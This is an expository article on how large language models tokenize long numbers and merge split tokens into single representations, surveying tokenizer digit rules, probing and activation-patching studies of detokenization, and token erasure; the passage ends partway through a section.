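# How language models combine the tokens of a long number into one representation

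## How numbers are split into tokens, and what combining them requires

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, called a token, from the tokens before it. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand long) for each token. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. Long numbers are nearly always split into several tokens because no vocabulary can include them all. Depending on the model, 48,317,256 may be split into three tokens or eight, and no single token determines how large the number is.

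A model has to relate the tokens of a split number to one another before it can compare that number with another or add something to it. Assembly is the process that brings information from the number's tokens together at one position in the text. It is a case of what researchers call detokenization in text generally, where the pieces of a split word are merged into one representation. Numbers have to be combined more precisely than words, because shifting the digits by one place changes the value by a factor of ten.

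### Ways of splitting a number

Most tokenizers learn their vocabulary by byte pair encoding, an algorithm that starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. Without special rules for digits, it creates tokens for whichever digit strings were common in the data. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, checked every three-digit string against GPT-3's vocabulary and found that nearly all multiples of ten have their own token, while many of their neighbours do not. GPT-2's tokenizer is similarly inconsistent, splitting 2249 into 2|249, 2250 into 22|50 and 2251 into 225|1.

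Later developers replaced this with fixed rules, the simplest of which is one digit per token. *Benford's Curse* (2025) lists Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 among the models that use this rule. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi et al., 2025), a comparison of fourteen tokenizers, reports the same for Qwen 3.

GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 instead group digits in threes from the left, with any remainder at the end, so 1337 becomes 133|7. Llama 3 has a token for every integer from 0 to 999 (Levy and Geva, 2024, *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*). Anthropic has not published the rule for its Claude models, but a reverse-engineered version in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) also uses groups of one to three digits.

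A few models group digits from the right, as people do when they write commas. For example, the tokenizer of Trinity Large, an open model, splits 1234567 into 1|234|567 (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*).

| Rule | Models | Tokens for 48317256 |
|---|---|---|
| One digit per token | Mistral 7B, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and 3 | 4, 8, 3, 1, 7, 2, 5, 6 |
| Groups of three from the left | Llama 3, GPT-4, GPT-4o | 483, 172, 56 |
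| Groups of three from the right | Trinity Large | 48, 317, 256 |
| Whatever the algorithm learned | GPT-2, GPT-3 | no fixed pattern |

The commas in 48,317,256 are for the reader. The model's input in this example is 48317256, because a comma in the input would become a token and change the grouping.

### The place value of a chunk

A chunk is the group of digits that one token of a longer number holds. Llama 3 has three chunks for the running example, 483|172|56, and they make up the number as follows:

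48,317,256 = 483 × 10⁵ + 172 × 10² + 56

A chunk's place value is the power of ten it is multiplied by. Here, the chunk 483 is multiplied by 10⁵ because five digits follow it. In 4,831, which Llama 3 splits as 483|1, the same token stands for 4,830. In 48,317, split as 483|17, it stands for 48,300. The token's starting vector is the same in all three cases, so the model can't determine the amount from that vector alone. In general, if a number has k chunks and the last one has r digits, then each earlier chunk j is multiplied by 10 to the power 3(k − 1 − j) + r. The model therefore needs both the number of chunks that follow and the length of the last one.

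Schwartz, Choshen and colleagues (2024), in *NumeroLogic*, attribute part of language models' weakness in arithmetic to this dependence on later digits, which affects every scheme in the table to some degree. The 4 in 4|8|3|1|7|2|5|6 means forty million only because seven digits come after it. Grouping digits from the right reduces the uncertainty, because each group is then multiplied by a power of one thousand. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, use this property to treat such groups as single digits in base 1000. But the group 317 could still mean 317, 317,000 or 317 million. Chetverina (2026), in *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning*, proposes attaching a marker to each group for thousands, millions and so on, so that the token itself would show its scale, but she has not yet tested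 the scheme on a model.

Grouping digits from the left creates a further difficulty, because the same digits fall into different chunks in numbers of different lengths. Llama 3 splits 317,256 into 317|256, but it splits 48,317,256 into 483|172|56. In *TokEval*, Meister (2026) scores tokenizers by how many of their boundaries fall where commas would go. In an eight-digit number, commas go after the second and fifth digits, but Llama 3 splits after the third and sixth, so none of its boundaries match. In a nine-digit number, all of them match.

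Singh and Strouse measured how the direction of grouping affects accuracy in addition. They gave GPT-3.5 eight worked examples and then asked it to add numbers with seven to nine digits. Writing the numbers with commas, which force grouping from the right, raised its accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8%. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators, such as # or a space, worked about as well as commas when they grouped digits from the right but did not help when they grouped them from the left, so the extra tokens were not the cause of the improvement. Most of the failures came from sums with more digits than either of the numbers added, such as 8,302,080 + 3,529,456 = 11,831,536. Grouped from the left, the first chunks of the two inputs, 830 and 352, are in units of ten thousand, while the first chunk of the answer, 118, is in units of a hundred thousand. GPT-3.5 without commas solved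 only 8.25% of problems of this type. When its wrong answers had the right number of digits, the first three digits were always correct and the fourth, where the second output token begins, was always wrong.

That difficulty includes writing the answer as well as reading the question. An experiment by Schwartz and colleagues separates the two. They trained a small model from scratch, with one character per token, and put the digit count in front of some numbers, so 42 became 2:42. This made the place value of each digit available in advance. Accuracy on three-digit addition was 88.37% without the count, 98.05% with it on the numbers to be added, and 89.34% with it only on the answer. In that model, at least, most of the gain came from adding the count to the input.

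Dietz and Klakow (2025), in *IGC*, ran into the same obstacle in Llama 3.1 8B. They built a calculator into the model just after one of its earliest layers. A trained component copies each number's digits from the model's vectors into fixed slots. When they numbered the slots from the units digit, which requires knowing how many digits follow each one, the component had serious problems. Numbering from the first digit solved them.

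### Where the whole number can first exist

Inside the model, every token position has its own vector, the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. A layer has two parts. Attention lets a position take in information from other positions: it gives each of them a weight and adds up what they supply in proportion. The MLP, or feedforward network, then transforms the vector at each position separately. With x₁, x₂ and so on for the vectors that enter a layer, and leaving out the rescaling steps that most models include, Feng and colleagues write the update at position i in this form:

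hᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(xᵢ; x₁, …, xᵢ)

new xᵢ = hᵢ + MLP(hᵢ)

The list in the first line stops at xᵢ because of the causal mask, which lets a position draw only on itself and earlier positions. At the token 483, the model therefore can't have information about 172 or 56, however many layers it has. At 172, it can have the first six digits. All eight digits can first be present at 56, the number's last token, and they can also be present at any later position, such as a plus sign or an equals sign after the number.

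The last token of a number does not always show that the number is over. A Llama 3 chunk with one or two digits must be the last, because the tokenizer would have added any further digit to it. A three-digit chunk may or may not be the last. After 483|172, the number may be complete at 483,172, or another chunk may follow. In a model with one digit per token, every digit is ambiguous in this way until the next token.

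To assemble the number at 56, attention has to bring in the contents of the two earlier chunks, which takes at least one layer. The result must also preserve their order, since 172|483|56 is a different number with the same chunks. To represent the number's size, the model must scale each chunk by its place value. It could do this without looking ahead by multiplying the running value by 1,000 for each full chunk (by 10 or 100 for a shorter one) and adding the new chunk, which gives 483, then 483,172, then 48,317,256. But each step depends on the result of the one before, so a model that worked this way would need more layers for longer numbers.

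### Probes and activation patching

Most of the evidence on whether a model does any of this comes from two methods. One is the probe, a small model that researchers train to predict some quantity, such as the first digit of a number, from a hidden vector. They collect vectors for many numbers, fit the probe on most of them and test it on the rest. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, while other probes fit a circular pattern or use a small neural network. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), linear probes did poorly on three-digit arithmetic problems, but other probes accurately recovered the model's output from its deeper layers. The failure of one kind of probe therefore does not show that the information is absent. Even when a probe succeeds, it shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

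Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an internal vector. Researchers run the model on two inputs, replace a vector in one run with the corresponding vector from the other, and see whether the output changes. Suppose the inputs ask the same question about 48317256 and 92617256, which Llama 3 splits as 483|172|56 and 926|172|56. Only the first chunk differs. The two runs start with identical vectors at the position of 56, so exchanging them before the first layer does nothing. If exchanging them a few layers later changes the answer, information about the first chunk must have reached that position by then, and the rest of the model must use it.

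Related interventions overwrite or adjust a vector without a second run. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) intervenes on the outputs of Llama 3 8B's layers, using sums whose numbers each fit in one token. This restriction is common, and it means the model doesn't have to combine tokens to represent a number in the sum.

### Three forms the number could take

The last number token may hold a scalar value, with one direction or curve in its vector representing the number's overall size. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) argues for such a code because linear probes can read the values of input numbers from early layers. If the model relies on this code, a single probe at the position of 56 should recover the size of numbers it wasn't trained on. Reading the units digit from the same code would be very hard, since it takes a precision of about one part in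 48 million. A patch at 56 should make the model answer as if the number were 92,617,256, and moving the vector slightly along the probe's direction should give a slightly larger number, with carries between digits where needed.

Alternatively, the last number token may store the digits or the chunks side by side, each in its own part of the vector. Levy and Geva argue for a digit-wise representation. Separate probes at 56 should then recover each digit or each chunk, including those from earlier tokens. Swapping the entire vector would have the same effect whether it stores a scalar value or separate parts, so it can't distinguish the two. Replacing only the part for the ten-millions digit can, because it should change that digit alone, turning 48,317,256 into, say, 98,317,256. Probes can also show whether the vector records place value or only order. If it records only order, a probe for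 "first chunk" may work across numbers of all lengths where a probe for "ten-millions digit" fails.

The model may also never combine the tokens into one representation. Each digit or chunk would stay at its own position, and later positions would read it when a calculation required it. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) describes models as processing numbers piece by piece, but bases this on the models' design and errors, not on internal measurements. If the tokens do stay separate, a probe at 56 should find 56 but do no better than chance on 483, which a probe at the first token should find easily. The patch at 56 should have no effect at any layer. The same patch at 483 should change the answer, up to the layer by which later positions have read the information needed for the calculation.

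Real results can fit more than one of these descriptions. If a linear probe can read every digit, it can also read the number's size, because the size is the sum of the digits multiplied by fixed powers of ten. A successful probe for size is therefore weak evidence against stored digits. Attention also copies information without deleting the original, so 483 can remain at its own position after a copy has reached the last number token. Probes would find both copies, and only interventions can show which one the later layers use.

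## How the pieces of a split word are merged at its last token

Researchers have studied detokenization, the merging of several tokens into one representation, most closely in words, because it is easier to measure there than in numbers. The word "table" usually has its own token, but a researcher can also give the model the two tokens "ta" and "ble". If the model merges them, its vector at "ble" should come to resemble the vector it computes for the single token. Using this comparison, along with probes and interventions, several groups have worked out where the pieces of a word are merged and which parts of the model merge them.

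### One vector for a whole word

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, first tested whether the vector at a word's last token differs from the one at a nonword's last token. They worked mainly with Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, numbered from 0 to 31. They took 10,000 words that the tokenizer splits into two, three or four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling tokens between words. Each token kept its usual place, so "ing" still came at the end. A probe then labelled each new vector as coming from a word or a nonword, based on the four nearest vectors in its training data. The probe did little better than chance in the first layers, but its accuracy rose steeply between layers 2 and 6 and peaked at 89% at layer 13.

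To check whether the probe was detecting only that certain tokens often occur together, Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test at the second-to-last token of longer words, where the sequence is just as familiar but the word is incomplete. Accuracy there reached only 61%. The probe tended to misclassify rare words such as "Unitarianism" as nonwords, and wordlike strings such as "nonwith" as words.

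A vector can separate words from nonwords without identifying the word, so the researchers ran two further tests to check whether it also identifies the word. In one, they split single-token words into two to five pieces and applied the logit lens, a method that compares a hidden vector with the vectors of all tokens in the vocabulary and returns the closest. The method is normally used to read the model's next prediction, but here they used the model's input vectors for the comparison because they wanted to know which word the current position represented. For example, if "cats" is split as ca|ts, the vector at "ts" should be closest to the one for "cats". Matches became common after the first few layers and exceeded 80% at around layer 15, and 93.2% of the words matched in at least one layer. When a typing error had caused the split, about 40% of the vectors still matched the correctly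 spelled word.

The other test used words that have no token of their own, so their vectors could not be matched to a vocabulary entry. It relied on Patchscopes, which inserts a hidden vector into a second prompt and has the model describe it in text. The second prompt asked the model to repeat a word twice, with the vector from the word's last token in place of the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote the full word in 64% of cases, although the prompt contained none of its tokens. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector worked. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model may have no internal entry for these words, but a vector could also contain the word without the prompt getting the model to write it.

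This test is directly relevant to numbers because it shows that a single vector can hold enough information to regenerate several tokens in the right order. The merged vectors also work as ordinary input. The same group converted them into new vocabulary entries for Llama 2, briefly training two adjustment matrices and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. On Wikipedia text, the model with the larger vocabulary predicted 51.9% of next tokens correctly, compared with 52.2% for the original.

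### Attention first, then the MLP

Only attention moves information between positions, so it has to act first. Kaplan and colleagues measured the attention weight from the second token to the first in 5,571 two-token words from Wikipedia. The weight was high in the first few layers and then fell by up to 90%. Attention to the preceding token was significantly higher for split words than for single-token words in layers 1 and 2, but was lower from layer 3 to layer 17.

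In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) blocked attention to test whether the model needs the information, which weights of this kind do not show. They gave Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 3B exam questions split into single characters, then checked whether the normal tokens became readable from the hidden vectors. At the best layer, between 51% and 97% did, depending on the model and the questions. Fewer became readable when the researchers stopped characters of the same token from attending to one another in the first five layers. Blocking from an early layer onward also lowered the models' accuracy considerably, while blocking only the later layers lowered it much less.

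Yang and colleagues then removed the component of each vector that pointed towards the recovered token. Accuracy again fell most when the removal began in the early layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, only about a quarter of the tokens were readable that early, but removing them caused a large drop in accuracy. Most of the others became readable in later layers, where removing them made little difference. A token that a researcher can read from a late layer may therefore not affect the answer.

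The MLP contributes to the merge after attention has brought the pieces together. When Kaplan and colleagues applied the logit lens to the MLP outputs alone, the full word appeared a few layers earlier than in the residual stream. They then split words such as "eating" into eat|ing, found the MLP outputs at "ing" that matched "eating", and set those outputs to zero. This affected only about 5% of layers, but the share of words readable from the residual stream fell from 85% to 18%. Zeroing the same number of random outputs had almost no effect.

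Part of that fall follows from the design, since the researchers removed the vectors that pointed towards the word they were trying to read. A second experiment avoids this problem by testing how well the model can use the word. The researchers asked Llama 2 for the capitals of countries whose names they had split in two. It answered 88% correctly, compared with 95% for unsplit names. Zeroing random MLP outputs reduced the 88% to 74%, and zeroing those that matched the country's name reduced it to 41%.

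### The components responsible in Llama 2 7B

To find the individual components, Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching on the same model. They took words that have their own token, split each into two, and compared the results at layer 30, near the end of the model. Their measure, canonicity, is the cosine similarity of two vectors:

canonicity = cos(vector at the last token of the split word, vector at the single token)

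Cosine similarity equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The result depends heavily on where the word is split. After ad|vanced, the model predicted nearly the same next tokens as after "advanced", including "technology". After advance|d, it predicted "raft" and "iet", which would complete "draft" and "diet" if the final d were the start of a new word. Among the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's top prediction for the next token matched its top prediction after the unsplit word 78% of the time, compared with 24% among the lowest fifth.

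Busigin and Pinter matched successful splits with failed ones that shared a token. For example, po|or has a canonicity of 0.91 and err|or only 0.48. Both end in the same token, so before attention acts, the vectors at the second position are identical. Any later difference between them must come from the first token. The researchers copied one component's output at "or" from the successful run into the failed run and measured how far the result moved towards the model's vector for "poor":

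share of gap closed = (patched − failed) ÷ (successful − failed)

All three terms are similarities to the vector for "poor". A value of 0% means the patch did nothing, and 100% means the failed run now represents "poor" as well as the successful one does.

Across 6,409 such pairs, patches before layer 1 (the model's second layer) had no effect. Replacing the attention output of layer 1 raised the average similarity from 0.44 to 0.69. This closed 53% of the gap to the successful splits, which averaged 0.91, and no other single component closed as much. After the patch, the model's first choice of next token matched its choice for the other word in 27.6% of cases, up from 3.5%. An attention output taken from an unrelated word closed only 1% of the gap on that measure.

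Attention also passes information between separate words, so the effect might have nothing to do with merging. As a control, Busigin and Pinter applied the same patch to 1,000 ordinary two-word sequences, such as "the cat" paired with "a cat". No single token stands for "the cat", so they measured similarity to the vector from the other run instead. On this measure, the patch closed 50.8% of the gap for split words and 6.2% for ordinary word pairs, so layer 1 attention has about eight times as much influence when the two tokens belong to one word.

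An attention layer has several heads, which separately gather information from other positions. Three of the heads in layer 1 carried most of the signal. Head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap, heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%, and all three together closed 39%, which is more than the sum of the separate effects. The effect came from the content that these heads copied from the first token, and changing where they directed their attention made almost no difference. The copied vectors pointed only slightly towards the whole word's input vector, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053, so the model still has to form the word from the information about the first token that attention delivers.

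Comparing split words that share their first token shows where the merge happens. The split fo|lder succeeds, with a canonicity of 0.94, while fo|od fails, with 0.51. Attention brings nearly the same vector from "fo" in both cases, and exchanging the attention outputs closed only 1% of the gap. Exchanging the outputs of layer 1's MLP closed 53%. Setting that MLP's output to zero in successful runs lowered canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78. Zeroing layer 0's MLP had a similar effect, while zeroing any MLP after layer 3 had very little. No single component closed the whole gap in either kind of pair, so layer 1 contributes the most to the merge but depends on the layers around it.

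### Longer words and other models

To measure how many layers the merging takes, Busigin and Pinter patched the whole residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time, and noted the first layer at which this closed at least 80% of the gap. For two-token words in Llama 2 7B, that was layer 2. They then split words into as many as six tokens and compared words that differed only in the first token. Three-token words reached the threshold at layer 5 and six-token words at layer 6, so the third token added three layers, while the next three together added only one. The distance between the differing token and the last token also matters. When three-token words differed in the middle token instead of the first, they reached the threshold at layer 3.

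Information from the first token travels partly through the tokens in between. The researchers showed this by replacing the vectors at the middle positions of a successful run with those from its failed partner. The middle tokens are the same in both words, so the vectors differ only in what attention has brought from the first token, and replacing them would do no harm if the last token did not use them. In five-token words, each middle position mattered for two or three layers, and this window moved about one layer deeper with each step along the word. Replacing all the middle positions at once lowered canonicity by up to 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words. In words of four and five tokens, the combined damage was 1.4 to 1.6 times the sum of the separate effects, which suggests that one middle position can partly make up for the loss of another. Attention at the last position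 can also read the first token directly.

Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in all twelve models they tested, but the depth varied with how a model encodes position. GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT add a learned vector for each absolute position (first, second and so on) to the token's vector. Llama 2, Gemma 2, Pythia and GPT-J use rotary encoding, which rotates the vectors that attention compares, so the comparison depends directly on the distance between two tokens. BLOOM uses ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. The table gives the layer at which the last token reached the 80% mark in eight of the models.

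| Model | Position encoding | Layers in model | Two tokens | Three tokens | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | Rotary | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 2 7B | Rotary | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Rotary | 26 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Rotary | 32 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM 7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Learned absolute | 24 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned absolute | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |
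| OPT 6.7B | Learned absolute | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |

Neither model size nor tokenizer explains the difference. GPT-J and OPT 6.7B are about the same size and share GPT-2's tokenizer, yet for two-token words GPT-J needs layer 1 and OPT 6.7B needs layer 10. Busigin and Pinter propose, but have not tested, that a head with direct access to distance can select the preceding token in one step, while a model with absolute positions first has to compute which token that is.

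GPT-2's weights do contain a preference for nearby tokens from the start. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found it in the smallest GPT-2 without running the model on any text. In the first layer, the vector at each position is the sum of a token vector e and a position vector p. Leaving out the rescaling, the score that a head at position i gives to an earlier position j is

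(eᵢ + pᵢ) W (eⱼ + pⱼ)ᵀ + b (eⱼ + pⱼ)ᵀ

where W and b are fixed by training. Multiplying this out gives six terms, which the researchers examined separately.

The term eᵢWeⱼᵀ depends only on the two tokens and measures how strongly one attracts attention from the other. For the token "iens", head 7 gave its highest scores to "sap" and "Al", the beginnings of "sapiens" and "Aliens". On average, a token pair that occurs in web text outranked one that does not about 88% of the time. The terms that depend on position favoured nearby tokens. Together, the token and position terms direct attention to nearby tokens that are likely to belong to the same word.

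The first layer's weights show which tokens it favours, but most of the effect on the word builds up over several more layers. In GPT-2 Large and XL, Busigin and Pinter closed only 2.3% of the gap by patching the residual stream after layer 1. Kamoda and colleagues do not explain how the model reduces its attention to the preceding token when that token belongs to a different word.

### Stored words or continuous composition

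The two main studies disagree about what the MLP does. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as retrieving the word from an "inner lexicon" stored in its weights. They call this lexicon soft because a word's representation may combine several stored vectors and come from more than one layer. Busigin and Pinter argue that the MLP composes the word through a continuous transformation of its inputs. When they multiplied the output of layer 1's MLP by factors between 0 and 4, canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at 0 to 0.95 at the normal value of 1, then declined. They found no threshold at which the word suddenly appeared, and concluded that the MLP does not look up discrete entries.

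That experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if the MLP retrieved a stored vector m and added it to the residual stream r, multiplying its output by a factor α would give r + αm, whose direction also changes smoothly with α. A sudden change would appear only if later layers responded abruptly. The experiment's result is also consistent with a soft lexicon, since a blend of stored vectors can change continuously. A more direct test would vary the MLP's input and check whether its output changes gradually or jumps from one word to another.

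*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea of retrieval. The researchers regard the early layers' work on familiar names as an inefficient way of rebuilding a fixed lookup table, so they gave a model an actual table. It supplies a stored vector for the last few tokens, and the model adjusts how much of that vector to use. Their 27-billion-parameter model scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 2.4 points higher on MATH, a set of competition problems, than a model of the same size that used the same amount of computation. A table can evidently take over some of the early layers' work, but this does not establish that an ordinary model does that work by lookup.

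The trouble with rare words in the Llama 2 experiments suggests that familiarity matters in ordinary models. Both accounts can explain this, since a lexicon would lack entries for rare words and a learned transformation would work best on combinations that were common in training.

### How far the mechanism applies to numbers

The difference between the two accounts matters much more for long numbers. There are 90 million eight-digit numbers, while GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. A model might store frequent numbers such as 1945 or 1000000, but it cannot store every number. Even the explicit table that Cheng and colleagues built does not have a separate entry for every sequence of tokens, so different sequences can share one. *How to Leverage Digit Embeddings to Represent Numbers?* (2024) argues that common words appear often enough in training for models to learn how their pieces combine,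 but most numbers appear too rarely.

Numbers are easier in one respect, because a single rule covers all of them. The model has to learn the meaning of "sapiens" individually, since "sap" and "iens" don't determine it. The value of 483|172|56 follows exactly from its chunks and their place values, so a model that had learned the rule could apply it to numbers that were not in its training data. But the result must also be correct to the last digit. High canonicity would not guarantee this, because the vectors for 347 and 348 may themselves be very similar.

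Attention would also have to select tokens differently. The first-layer head in GPT-2 finds "sap" partly because it so often precedes "iens". In a number, almost any chunk can precede any other, so the particular digits are little help in determining which tokens belong together. Attention would have to rely on position and on the neighbouring tokens being digits. If the timing in Llama 2 still applied, a number with three chunks would be merged at its last token by about layer 5. With one digit per token, 48317256 has eight tokens, two more than the longest words in the experiments.

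No published study appears to have tested this merging by taking a number that a pretrained model normally receives as one token, such as 347, splitting it into 3|4|7 and comparing the resulting vectors. Many models do not allow the comparison. *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) shows that Llama 2 and Gemma split even a date such as 10271606 into single digits, so neither has a multi-digit token to compare against. Llama 3 has a token for 347, so the experiment is possible with that model.

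The evidence on such splits in pretrained models concerns the models' answers. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the school mathematics word problems of GSM8K one character at a time. Accuracy fell from 82% to 66%, but splitting either the numbers or the words could have caused the drop. They also tested sums and differences of ten-digit numbers. Accuracy rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when they grouped the digits in threes from the right, so that 8492079913 became 8|492|079|913. Llama's tokenizer never splits a ten-digit number this way, so the model cannot depend on having memorized its usual token sequences. It may still have worked with the chunks separately instead of merging them.

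The closest controlled comparison of 347 as one token with 3|4|7 as three comes from *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026). Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann trained small four-layer models from scratch to add three-digit numbers, separately varying whether the input and the answer used whole-number tokens or single digits. Models that wrote the answer in digits learned quickly and reliably with either form of input, while models that wrote it as one token learned less reliably. The researchers conclude from this that the form of the input matters little.

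The accuracy figures qualify that conclusion. Among the five best versions of each model that wrote whole-number answers, those that received digits solved 98.9% of problems, and those that received whole numbers solved 85.3%. The task also makes combining the digits unusually easy, because every number has three digits, written with the units first, so each digit's place value is fixed. Baeumel and colleagues probed for the answer's digits at the equals sign and did not compare the vectors of the input numbers.

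Splitting can even help a model learn the structure of numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) compares two models trained on six-digit addition, one with three-digit chunks and one with a single token for most numbers. Only the model with chunks learned vectors from which a probe could read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 (the last is the units digit), possibly because there are only about a thousand chunks, so each occurs far more often in training than any one six-digit number. Since these were separate models, the comparison does not show whether one model would give a number the same vector whether it was split or kept as one token.

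Dates resemble both words and numbers, since they are strings of digits with a familiar meaning. Bhatia and colleagues asked Qwen 2.5 models questions such as whether 28052025 is the same date as 28th of May 2025, and trained a probe to read the answer from each layer. In larger models, the probe could read the answer at earlier layers. But it read vectors from the last token of the whole prompt, so the experiment shows when the model had compared the dates, but not whether it had merged each date's digits at that date's last token.

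An experiment on Llama 3 could use much the same design as the one for words. The splits 3|47 and 9|47 end in the same token, so patching at 47 would show which layer brings in the first digit. Comparing the representation at 47 with the vectors for 347 and 947 would show whether the model had merged the pieces. Even if it had, this would not explain how it handles longer numbers, because it could be recognizing one of the thousand numbers that have their own tokens. A longer number such as 48317256 has no single token to use for the comparison.

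## What the last token forgets about the tokens before it

Once a model has merged a word's tokens at the last one, the vector there may no longer show which tokens went into it. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) reported evidence of this loss in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* and named it token erasure. Over the early layers, a probe at the last token of a word or name becomes much worse at identifying the tokens that make it up. This loss would be more serious for a number than for a word, because a number has no meaning apart from its digits.

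### Probes for neighbouring tokens

The researchers trained linear probes on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Each probe takes the vector at one position and predicts, from the model's whole vocabulary, the token at a fixed offset from that position. The offsets run from −3 to +1, where −1 is the previous token, 0 the current one and +1 the next. Each model needed 170 probes, one for every offset at each of the 32 layers, the input vectors and the final output. The training data was 428,000 tokens of the Pile, a large collection of mixed text, so the probes had no special training on words or names.

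On ordinary text, the probes gradually lose accuracy on the current and previous tokens from layer to layer and gain accuracy on the next token. To test whether the last token of a name behaves differently, Feucht and colleagues took 5,063 statements of fact that Llama 2 completed correctly, such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica", and compared the last token of each subject with all the other tokens. At the last token of the subject, accuracy on the current and preceding tokens fell steeply by about layer 10. The other tokens showed no such drop. The researchers had expected the last token's vector to store the rest of the name, because earlier studies had found that models collect facts about a name at its last token.

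The same drop appeared at the last tokens of 80,606 multi-token words from Wikipedia. Llama 3 8B showed a similar pattern on 5,495 facts and 91,935 words, even though its vocabulary is four times as large.

Two comparisons link the drop to merging. When the subject was a single token, the probes correctly identified the token before it almost every time, so being the subject of a sentence does not cause erasure. The drop was also much weaker for the first and middle tokens of longer names than for the last. The depth of the drop is also consistent with merging, since Busigin and Pinter found that Llama 2 7B does most of the merging by layers 2 to 6. But the 2024 experiments read vectors without changing them, so they cannot show that merging causes the drop.

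### The erasure score

Feucht and colleagues turned this pattern into a score for how strongly a run of tokens behaves like a single unit. It starts from the fall in a probe's probability for the correct token between layer 1 and layer 9:

δ(t, i) = P₁(token at t + i) − P₉(token at t + i)

Here t is the position whose vector the probe reads, and i is the offset. For a run of n tokens from position p to position q, the score is

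ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σ ± δ(t, i)] ÷ (1 + 2n)

The sum covers every position in the run and the offsets −1 and −2. A term is added if the token at t + i lies inside the run and subtracted if the token comes before it. The separate term δ(q, 0) raises the score when the last token's identity fades. Dividing by the number of terms makes runs of different lengths comparable.

As an example, take the phrase "guards were patrolling", with the last word split as pat|rolling, and suppose the probes give these probabilities:

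| Vector read at | Token to name | Layer 1 | Layer 9 | Fall | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rolling | rolling | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | + |
| rolling | pat | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 | + |
| rolling | were | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 | − |
| pat | were | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | − |
| pat | guards | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 | − |

The score for pat|rolling is (0.70 + 0.70 − 0.05 − 0.10 − 0.05) ÷ 5 = 0.24. The fragment "rolling" alone gets (0.70 − 0.70 − 0.05) ÷ 3, or about −0.02, because "pat" is now outside the run and its loss lowers the score. Real text gives similar contrasts. In an example that Feucht and colleagues published with their code, "dramatic" scores 0.58, while "itions", the end of "compositions", scores −0.33.

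The score ψ rises with forgetting inside the run, but also when the tokens before the run become easier to name between layers 1 and 9. In a two-token run, only two of the five terms have a plus sign, so forgetting inside the run cannot raise ψ above 0.4. "Storm", a two-token run, scores 0.72 in the published list for Llama 2, so the tokens before it must have become easier to name between those layers.

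To find a model's units in a text, the researchers scored every possible run of tokens and accepted runs from the highest score down, skipping any that overlapped one already accepted. They did this for 500 Wikipedia articles and kept the multi-token runs that occurred more than once. They regard these runs as a sample of the model's implicit vocabulary, meaning the words, names and phrases that it treats as units even though no single token represents them.

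For Llama 2, the method returned 1,808 sequences, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or names. For Llama 3, it returned 892, of which only 5% were. On text from the Pile, the shares were about 30% and 3%. The method also missed nearly all the multi-token words in the articles. Its list for Llama 2 contained 1.6% of them, and its list for Llama 3 about 0.1%. Ending the comparison at layer 5, 13, 17 or 21 instead of layer 9 reduced the 1.6% to 0.3% or less.

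A low score is therefore almost no evidence that a model has failed to merge a sequence. A high score is harder to interpret, because nobody has a correct list of a model's units to check against. Llama 3 has single tokens for many words that Llama 2 splits, so its list contains more phrases. "Thank you for your understanding" counts as an error in the 3% figure, but the model may well treat it as a unit. It probably doesn't treat "an unincorpor", which is also on one of Llama 3's lists, as a unit.

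### Why a probe's accuracy can fall

A fall in accuracy could have at least three causes. The information may be gone from the vector, the model may have re-encoded it in another form, or the probe may no longer fit the vectors it is applied to.

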